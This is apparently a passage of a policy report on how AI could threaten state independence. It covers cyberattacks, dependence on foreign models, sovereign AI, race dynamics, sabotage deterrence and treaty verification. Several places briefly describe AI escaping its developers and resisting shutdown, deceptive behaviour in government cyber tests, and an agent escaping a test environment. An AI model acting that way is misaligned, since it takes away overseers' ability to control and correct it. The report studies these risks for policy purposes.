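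Such shifts have ended states' independence before. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a study published by OpenAI, recall that steamships and the malaria drug quinine extended the reach of European armies in the nineteenth century. Neither was a weapon, and no European power dominated the rest, but most African states lost their independence within a few decades. There is much less evidence that AI will have a comparable effect. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because it was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use it.

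### Weapons of mass destruction in more hands

Mitre's third danger is AI that acts as a "malicious mentor", taking a non-expert through each step of making a dangerous weapon and answering questions when something goes wrong. He points out that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than it could have. AI agents might make a weapon easier to build by doing some of the work themselves.

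National security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warned that AI was lowering the barriers to chemical and biological misuse faster than defences could improve. Their warning is informed opinion and does not measure how much AI would help an actual attacker.

An epidemic could kill millions without ending a state's independence, because a terrorist group that can spread a disease still cannot govern a country. The danger to independence grows if an enemy is ready to exploit the epidemic. Smallpox spread through the Aztec capital in 1520, and Spanish forces and their local allies conquered the weakened city the next year. A government might also respond to the threat by watching its whole population so closely that its political system changes. Deterrence would help little, since a state cannot threaten to retaliate against a group it cannot identify.

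### Loss of control and instability

AI that acts on its own could threaten self-government even without a foreign conqueror. Mitre describes a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its developer's computers, operates across the internet and resists being turned off because that would stop it from reaching its goal. Officials could also lose control gradually, by handing over decisions to AI until they can no longer run the country without it. In the survey, 39 percent of respondents ranked this gradual loss among the top threats to national security.

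One of the summer 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted against real computer systems happened during cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to CyberScoop, AISI stressed that the models had not escaped, since its staff had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, but it did report "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors". These incidents do not show that an AI system could hold out against a government determined to stop it. The survey respondents' median estimate was a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but they disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 75 percent.

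Instability, the last item on Mitre's list, can arise even if advanced AI does not exist. A government may attack a rival, or build up its forces, because it wrongly believes the rival is close to a breakthrough. Mitre argues that states' beliefs about AI could matter as much as what AI can do.

### What security officials told OpenAI

For *AI and International Security*, Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 people, including former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, and the heads of RAND and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Almost all were from American security institutions or universities, and one was OpenAI's own chief economist. OpenAI sells AI to governments, so it benefits if officials think AI is important to national power.

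None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict the future. Many thought the main question was whether armed forces could absorb the technology. Danzig compared an army that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The study sorts AI's possible effects into three dimensions of statecraft, and the first is **force and deterrence**. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of normal progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. It is unknown whether AI can speed up such research this much, since METR's later evidence from Anthropic concerned only AI models.

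The second dimension is **resources**. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. If important abilities require far more computing power than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China will gain them, and other countries could become militarily irrelevant unless they reach an international agreement. If these abilities require very little computing power, small groups may be able to develop destabilising weapons. Either outcome would be bad for a medium-sized state. A government can also weaken itself by spending too much on the wrong kind of AI.

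To track this, the study proposes measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how long its government would need to redirect computers to a national purpose in an emergency. A country with many scattered data centres might do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

The third dimension is **the ability to understand rivals**, which depends partly on secrets. AI might work out what ministers decided in private from their past behaviour, without a spy or a leak. In the survey, 87 percent of practitioners agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from public data. A capable AI system might also rediscover technical secrets, including weapons secrets. This happened with public-key cryptography, now a basis of internet security, which British intelligence invented and kept secret for years until outside researchers published the idea. A breakthrough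 made inside a data centre, however, could be almost impossible for other countries to see.

Pruet and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of these changes are. They argue that the range of serious opinion is too wide to be useful for planning, since some forecasts predict little change and others predict that the basis of deterrence will disappear. They also suspect that this uncertainty has created a "false stability", in which governments do nothing because expensive preparations seem premature.

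### Cyberattacks on essential services

Even without AI, an attacker who can shut down power, water or hospitals can put pressure on a government without invading. Britain and EU member states blamed Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's electricity grid in December 2025, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). If the attack had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost power in winter. AI could let more attackers attempt such operations, and against more targets at once.

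AISI tests this on simulated networks, with tasks that include a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs pumps and valves. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026. It found that models got further when they could use more computing power during the attack, with no sign of a limit, so an attacker with more money can get better results from the same model.

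Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both simulations. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts against the company and 3 of 10 against the industrial system. At a 30 percent success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. A real operator might notice the failed attempts, but those attempts could also do damage, because unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial equipment.

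These abilities spread quickly. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that models with freely downloadable weights are now four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare.

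Tests of planning gave mixed results. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the cybersecurity company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan how to achieve a specific goal. Three models produced a successful plan about 90 percent of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded only 18 to 32 percent of the time. Frenos did not name the models, and nobody tried the plans on a real plant.

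AI helped people much less in a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to AI and compared how many in each group completed three simulated attacks. Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with today's agents, which carry out many of the steps themselves.

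Attacks with AI agents have since reached real infrastructure. In August 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers made by Siemens, according to Greig's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026). In November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed its first cases in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Two days later its head, Florian Schütz, said there had been five attacks. Four breached their targets, including two operators of critical infrastructure, but none caused significant disruption, according to EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026).

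There is therefore good evidence that AI makes attacks easier, but only weak evidence that such attacks could end a state's independence. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for several hours in December 2015, and the Ukrainian government kept functioning. The risk is greatest if many services fail together during an invasion, or if a small country has too few specialists to restore them. Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how US government researchers used Claude to speed up simulated attacks on a model of a water treatment plant, so that operators could find weaknesses before attackers did. The survey respondents were hopeful about such uses but expected attackers to benefit before defenders.

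### Losing access to foreign AI

Most governments buy their most capable AI from American companies, and the United States has shown that it can take this access away. In June 2026, a US order about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 18 days. Nolan (2026) said in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that this had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch".

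There were earlier warnings. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) recalls that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American order, so users could not even open PDFs with them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

How much a government loses depends on what it uses the model for and how quickly it can find another. A ministry that uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch in an afternoon. A cyber defence agency may have no equal substitute for the model that is best at finding software flaws, and attackers may keep their access to it. An army that has built a foreign model into its intelligence work would have to test a replacement and retrain its analysts, perhaps during a crisis.

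A supplier's government can also gain influence without cutting anyone off. If a country's hospitals, tax office and army depend on the same American model, its leaders may drop a tax on American technology companies, or support an American war, because they fear losing access. The country would keep its borders and elections but have less freedom to decide its own policy.

Russia tried something similar with natural gas in 2022, when it cut most deliveries to Europe, but European countries paid more, found other suppliers and kept supporting Ukraine. Cutting off a supply can do great harm without changing a government's policy, and it gives every customer a reason to look for other suppliers. AI is easier to replace than gas in that a country can download another model within hours, but it is harder to replace if only two or three companies make models good enough for the task.

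The June shutdown shows that foreign access can disappear almost overnight. It shows less about how much damage such a loss can do, because the two models had been on the market for only three days and few organisations could have come to depend on them. The same interruption would do more harm in a country that had used a model throughout its public services for five years.

### What sovereign AI buys

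Governments have responded with "sovereign AI" programmes, which fund domestic data centres and models in local languages, and set up legal arrangements to keep data in the country or guarantee access to foreign models. These measures offer very different levels of protection.

| What the state has | If the foreign provider withdraws | What the state still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a foreign AI company | Service stops | The model and the computers |
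| A data centre at home that runs the company's model | Service stops, but the computers remain | Permission to use the model, new chips |
| An open-weight model on its own computers | Service continues | Better models, new chips |
| A model that its own developers trained | Service continues, and they can improve the model | New chips |

A data centre alone gives a country less independence than its cost might suggest. The French AI and Digital Council notes that hosting data and computing power in France might help in negotiations with Washington, but would not stop an American company from switching off its service. If American technology companies rent most of the capacity, French developers will have little left to use.

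Open-weight models are the cheapest way to keep basic services running. ORF Middle East, a think tank, considers Chinese ones good enough for most business tasks, at a fraction of the price of American models. A government can adapt them to its own language and laws, and nobody else can switch off a copy running on its own computers, though the developers can still stop releasing better versions.

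Sovereign AI programmes cannot easily reach the frontier. Private investors put over $100 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, according to figures cited by Pruet and colleagues, and India's national mission costs about one percent of that. Skilled people are also scarce. The French council says that outside a few companies such as Mistral, France offers developers very few chances to work on frontier models. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment, found that many national programmes lack clear funding or technical expertise.

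Owning a model does not guarantee control over what it has learned, either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an investigation of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. The archive's English-language content from a pro-Kremlin network grew from 37 items to about 40,000 in a year. The investigators also got an open-weight Llama model to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. A country that adapts such a model, or trains its own on the same archive, may pass foreign propaganda on to its citizens.

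### Proposals for middle powers

Few writers on middle powers recommend complete self-sufficiency. The Stanford and Carnegie memo suggests thinking of sovereignty as "agency", a country's ability to carry out choices that serve its interests. For most countries this would mean securing access to foreign AI while keeping something of their own to fall back on. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* likewise argues for setting priorities. For example, a government might run its own models for military communications and emergency services but accept foreign ones for translation.

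Others put more weight on being able to switch suppliers. Ito (2026), in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, argues that the advantage will come from being able to evaluate, choose and combine many models. ORF Middle East wants governments to plan how they would leave each supplier and to make systems interchangeable from the start. This is an inexpensive way to protect against losing one provider, but it would help less if Washington restricted all the leading American models at once.

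Middle powers could also use economic leverage to discourage others from cutting them off. The Stanford and Carnegie memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres, valuable local data and large markets as possible sources. But a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because AI companies would then look for other suppliers. Brazil has energy and India has data, but many poorer states have nothing that an AI company urgently needs.

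A more ambitious idea is a "third stack", a set of models, software and hardware independent of both the United States and China. Middle powers would agree on common standards and pool their purchases, giving developers a market large enough to be worth serving. Each member would have to pay for the shared system even when an American product was better or cheaper, and Washington could offer individual members attractive deals to leave. The French council favours similar measures within Europe, including giving preference to European suppliers in public contracts and using some publicly funded computing power for frontier research.

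The United States could instead promise reliable access in exchange for commitments on safety and security. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported that EU and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme in June 2026, but that Washington made no commitment at the time. Such a promise is worth little if a future president can cancel it, so a partner would still want a fallback.

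The value of all these plans depends on how far the best models pull ahead of open-weight ones. If open-weight models stay a few months behind, a country can keep most of its independence at a modest cost. But if a few companies gain a large and growing lead, a fallback will keep essential services running but may not protect the country against attackers who use much better AI.

### Whether these dangers justify exceptional measures

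A sceptic could accept that all these dangers exist and still see them as ordinary security problems. In October 2026, hackers spoiled food in French supermarkets by raising the temperature of refrigerators. They did not use AI; the refrigerators were connected directly to the internet and still had their default passwords. Schütz says AI agents also need a flaw to get into a system (Constantin (2026), in *Swiss cyber chief*). Britain's cyber agency expects AI mostly to expand the use of known methods. On this view, governments need better passwords, faster updates and several suppliers, which they can require through normal laws.

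AI's progress has also been fairly predictable. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from an industry body, says recent cyber abilities follow long-term trends. The French council adds that talk of catastrophe benefits large AI companies because it supports the idea that only a few firms should have the most advanced technology.

Even a predictable trend can move too fast for institutions to respond. Help Net Security cites METR's estimate that AI's ability in software engineering has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or increased roughly sevenfold a year. The Swiss cyber agency wants organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, but a water company may be unable to update its equipment that quickly without interrupting the water supply. In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped find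 in a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of life.

This is a good argument for acting faster and spending more, but most of the resulting measures would still be ordinary. Mitre itself advised the US government to understand the technology, experiment with it and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control. The case for exceptional powers is strongest for weapons that could kill millions, because a government cannot undo an epidemic. It is much weaker for dependence, which a country can reduce by buying from several suppliers and keeping a fallback.

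Exceptional measures can also make another country less secure. Mitre has warned that progress on one of the five problems could worsen another, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). When Washington restricted Anthropic's models on national security grounds, it gave its allies a reason to treat dependence on American AI as a threat.

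## Why fear of a rival's lead can produce racing, sabotage or war

Rivals react to exceptional measures more strongly than allies do, because they have more reason to expect the worst. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind, even if neither side wants a conflict. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States ordered hundreds of its own. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful ready to fire. The American build-up went ahead anyway, and the Soviet Union, now truly behind, spent the rest of the decade catching up.

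The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI makes offence and defence very hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a power company's software can help fix or exploit them, and one data centre can serve both a hospital and a weapons laboratory. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win it. One might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

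### A game with two states

A simple game shows when fear of a rival's lead produces a race. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Each of two states chooses whether to race or hold back. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it −1. If both hold back, each gets 0. Racing can also end in a catastrophe, such as a war or AI that escapes human control, which is worth −10 to both states. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if both race, and *q* the chance if only one does.

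If both states race, each is equally likely to win, so each state's expected payoff is 0 without a catastrophe and −10*p* overall. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. The other state's expected payoff is −(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or −1 − 9*q*.

| What a state can expect | Low risk: *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.02 | Middle risk: *p* = 0.15, *q* = 0.10 | High risk: *p* = 0.30, *q* = 0.20 |
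|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.78 | −0.10 | −1.20 |
| It holds back while the rival races | −1.18 | −1.90 | −2.80 |
| Both race | −0.50 | −1.50 | −3.00 |
| Best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Hold back |

At low risk, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −0.50, although each would have done better, with 0, if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At middle risk, each state does best to match its rival, because racing alone is slightly worse than shared restraint and being left behind is worse than racing together. At high risk, a state does best to hold back even if its rival races.

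Against a rival that holds back, racing is the better choice only if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. Against a rival that races, it is the better choice if *p* is below 0.1 + 0.9*q*, so the decision depends on how much danger a state adds by joining in. If a single racer already creates a 45 percent chance of catastrophe and a second raises it to 50 percent, joining is still slightly better than being left behind (−5.00 against −5.05). A government can therefore believe that a race is extremely dangerous and still enter it, because it thinks most of the danger will come from its rival.

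In the middle case, a state should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will do the same. Two governments that would both prefer restraint may race because neither is that confident.

The two governments may also disagree about the risks. If one believes the low-risk figures and the other believes the middle ones, the first races and the second follows. If the second believes the high-risk figures instead, it holds back and the first probably wins, so a worried government has a reason to hide its worries.

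A state that believes losing would end its independence might value losing at −5 instead of −1. Even at high risk, it would then rather race against a racing rival (−4.4) than be left behind (−6.0). Racing against a rival that holds back would still be worth −1.2. The belief therefore makes a state more willing to join a race, but gives it no reason to start one unless it expects its rival to race.

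Much of the dispute over racing is about *p* and *q*. Someone who thinks developers can control AI and rivals will not start a war over it should favour racing, while someone who thinks either danger is large should want both sides to hold back. The game is much simpler than reality, because it does not let governments watch each other, change course over several years or try to stop a rival's programme.

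### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They worry that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They expect that if a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, rivals would sabotage it preventively, and that this threat would discourage states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

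Sabotage could escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles. As a final step, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Three conditions have to hold for such threats to keep the peace:

- States must be able to see enough of each other's AI work to recognise a dangerous project.
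- The threat must have a known sender. A government that blames a failed training run on faulty chips will not be deterred by it.
- The conflict must stay limited, so that a state whose data centre is attacked does not assume that a full war has begun.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state can wait until it has been attacked before retaliating. A state that relies on sabotage must act before the other side's AI is powerful enough to protect itself. Suppose a project needs six months to go from the first clear sign of danger to a decisive advantage. If a rival state needs two months to notice the sign, two to confirm it and three to prepare an attack, it will attack a month too late.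 To attack in time, it would have to act on weaker evidence.

Such evidence may be hard to get. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress reliably than the strategy assumes. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but not a better algorithm running inside it. When METR investigated Anthropic, it could estimate the speed-up only within a wide range, even with the company's cooperation and internal data. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

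Poor visibility also produces false alarms. A rival might, for example, have a 5 percent chance of running a dangerous project in a given year. An intelligence service might detect such a project 90 percent of the time, but also raise the alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about a third of its alarms would then be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had no dangerous project.

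Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the whole approach in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Past sabotage partly supports their doubt. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, machines used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and continued enrichment. An AI developer could recover faster if it kept copies of its model weights in several places, but it could not quickly replace tens of thousands of destroyed chips.

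A forum essay, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that the threats would never settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choices. If so, states would keep testing each other's limits, and their uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the impulse to sabotage would exist anyway, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They think the right measures could turn this impulse into a more stable form of deterrence. Sabotage also does not have to succeed every time to deter, since a government may give up a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars if it expects a 50 percent chance of losing it.

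This is a good answer to critics who assume that governments could choose not to threaten each other. But it gives more reason to expect that states will attempt sabotage than to hope that the threat of sabotage will restrain them. Remote data centres and clear rules for escalation would help in either case, because both could keep an attack on an AI project from turning into a wider war.

### When the reasons for racing count against it

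Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two assumptions usually used to justify a race to superintelligence also make that race extremely dangerous. The assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

The danger begins with the rival's reaction. If China's leaders believe that American superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, they have a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

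- **China does not understand what superintelligence would mean.** Then it is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race against it.
- **The American project stays secret.** They think this is unlikely, because a project of that size would show in its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements.
- **China thinks it has a good chance of winning.** Then the race must be very close, and the United States has no spare time to spend on safety.

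Spying makes the problem worse. An American project helps China keep up if China can steal the research, and gives China more reason to attack if it cannot.

Even without a war, an AI system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be equally dangerous to its own country if people lost control of it. To give a decisive advantage, its abilities would also have to grow very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a system that obeyed its operators would give a few people enormous power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, although protecting democracy is the usual reason for wanting the United States to win. If a country had a three-in-four chance of avoiding each of war, loss of control and dictatorship, given that it had avoided the ones before, its chance of avoiding all three would be about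 42 percent.

Katzke and Futerman also show why a rational state might race despite these risks. Suppose the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, while holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build one. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. But an agreement that reduced China's chance to below 10 percent would make holding back the better choice.

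They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to match the other, as in the middle case of the game above. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11 percent sure its rival will cooperate, compared with 80 percent in the game above. How hard a trust dilemma is to solve depends on how much better shared restraint is than racing alone.

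The argument does not account for change over time. A government may race even if its rival does not yet recognise the importance of superintelligence, because it expects the rival to do so in two years and wants a head start. Governments are also unlikely to be certain that superintelligence would be decisive. If they thought this merely possible, the reward for winning and the rival's reason to attack would both be smaller, and it would be harder to judge which outweighed the other.

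In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four beliefs behind racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that a state's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. People who hold all four usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum value the outcomes for a state at 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

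They think this leaves out much of the cost. They list five kinds of catastrophe that racing could make more likely:

- AI with harmful goals takes power.
- People use obedient AI to seize power.
- A state starts a preventive war.
- Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over control to AI.

These dangers rest on largely different assumptions, so a reason to doubt one is little reason to doubt the others. If each of the five had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else. They accept that racing may make sense if a rival is certain to race, but a state's own behaviour can influence whether its rival does.

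A common argument for speed is that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them. AI may itself do much of this research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research, and would reduce *p* and *q* by less than supporters of a slowdown hope. But safety researchers could still use a pause to study existing models, and a race could lead developers to release new ones before the research is ready.

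It is disputed whether anyone is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that China is trying to reach it first. They also note that neither China nor the United States has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. An American programme to beat China could still lead China to start its own.

The three papers against racing are not fully independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* and co-wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Rendall, and both papers draw on *The Manhattan Trap*. Their agreement shows that the argument can be made in several ways, but it adds little evidence about how likely the dangers are.

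### Preventive war

States have sometimes gone to war because they feared that a rival would soon be too strong. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme. Bombing data centres might, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that still looks harmless.

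History supports some of this caution. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The attack destroyed the reactor but led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme.

Leaders might take greater risks if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States risked nuclear war to have Soviet missiles removed from Cuba. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might begin with a limited attack, using cyberweapons or conventional bombs, because it expected a restrained response. The ability to attack without nuclear weapons could therefore make war more likely, and a state that misjudged its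 rival's response might still end up in a nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues also see a danger of conflict over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would give both powers another reason to care who controls the island, and could make it harder to keep a crisis there from becoming a war. Even leaders who did not want to attack might fire early in such a crisis if they feared losing their nuclear weapons to a first strike.

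### War games and models

No real AI race has ended yet, so researchers have looked for evidence in games. The best-known example is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues. It draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players represent governments and AI companies and decide how to develop and use increasingly powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman report that states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. One explanation was that states not allied with the leader could see its AI as a threat to their existence if no earlier treaty guaranteed their independence. Players also made international agreements, though these often came under strain.

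The game can reveal paths to war that planners might overlook, but it is weak evidence of how likely those paths are. The findings come from the facilitators' experience rather than from a controlled experiment. Players know that the game is about dangerous AI and that they will not suffer if they start a war. They also have less advice and less time than a real president would.

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. The risk of disaster can rise with the number of teams and with their hostility to each other. It also rises when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. Deterrence by sabotage requires rivals to watch each other closely,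 so the information that makes their threats credible could also lead them to take more risks in a close race. The model does not include treaty inspections, which could inform each side about the other while holding both to limits.

### The case for keeping a lead

Supporters of racing raise the serious objection that if one country slows down and cannot check whether its rival has done so too, it may lose its lead and end up just as exposed to badly controlled AI, built by somebody else. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes this objection as common even among people who would like a slowdown.

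Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to focus more on safety at the most dangerous moment. A country two years ahead could spend a year making its systems safer and still arrive first, while one three months ahead could not. On this view, a race with a clear leader is safer than a close one, and helping the leader stay ahead reduces the risk for everyone.

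Some evidence suggests that leading developers will sacrifice speed for safety. OpenAI says that it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that this hurt its competitive position. But one company's decision after an alarming incident does not show that a government would do the same during a contest it considered a matter of survival.

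Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work between states. Aschenbrenner assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that it would then accept American terms or could be defeated without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety. Another problem, according to the analysis in *The Manhattan Trap*, is that a lead long enough for careful work may also be long enough to frighten a rival into sabotage or war, while a shorter lead is less threatening but leaves little time for that work.

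The plan is most convincing if a leader can stay ahead without alarming its rival, for example by sharing safety research and showing how it will limit its own power. Those steps would require some of the openness and trust that supporters of racing consider unrealistic.

### Whether anyone could verify restraint

Supporters of racing and supporters of an agreement disagree mainly about whether an agreement could be verified. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and only loosely tied to the rest of the economy. Arms inspections have worked in the past under those conditions. As of late 2026 this looks doubtful for AI, because companies develop frontier models in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, and they sell versions of the same models to businesses, so inspectors would have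 to check what the chips were doing as well as count them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by proposing a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the compute used in training and forbid dangerous research. People could keep using existing AI. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check how their owners used them. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk and so accepts very intrusive controls.

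Chips are large, expensive and made by few companies, which makes them easier to control than ideas. But as algorithms improve, developers need less hardware for the same result. Rendall and colleagues warn that people may eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available computers. Inspections could delay the problem for years but not solve it permanently, and they would have to cover more and more machines.

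In the game, a state at middle risk needs to be more than 80 percent confident that its rival is holding back. Inspections could give both states that confidence, and both would then want to comply. At low risk, a state gains 0.78 by racing even when it is certain that its rival is holding back, so the agreement would also need penalties. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 1.56, which is more than winning is worth. A treaty is therefore hardest to sustain when governments think the danger is small, and easier when they agree that it is large.

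Deterrence and treaties also rely on much of the same information. States that can see each other's projects well enough to know when to sabotage them may also see enough to verify compliance with a limit. If the projects are too easy to hide, both approaches are likely to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that a treaty without verification "would be toothless".

### Proposals for agreed limits

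In 2026, support for slowing down spread to the companies building the technology. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss this at their AI dialogue in September. It suggested they start by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and by exchanging research, steps that would require much less trust than limits on training.

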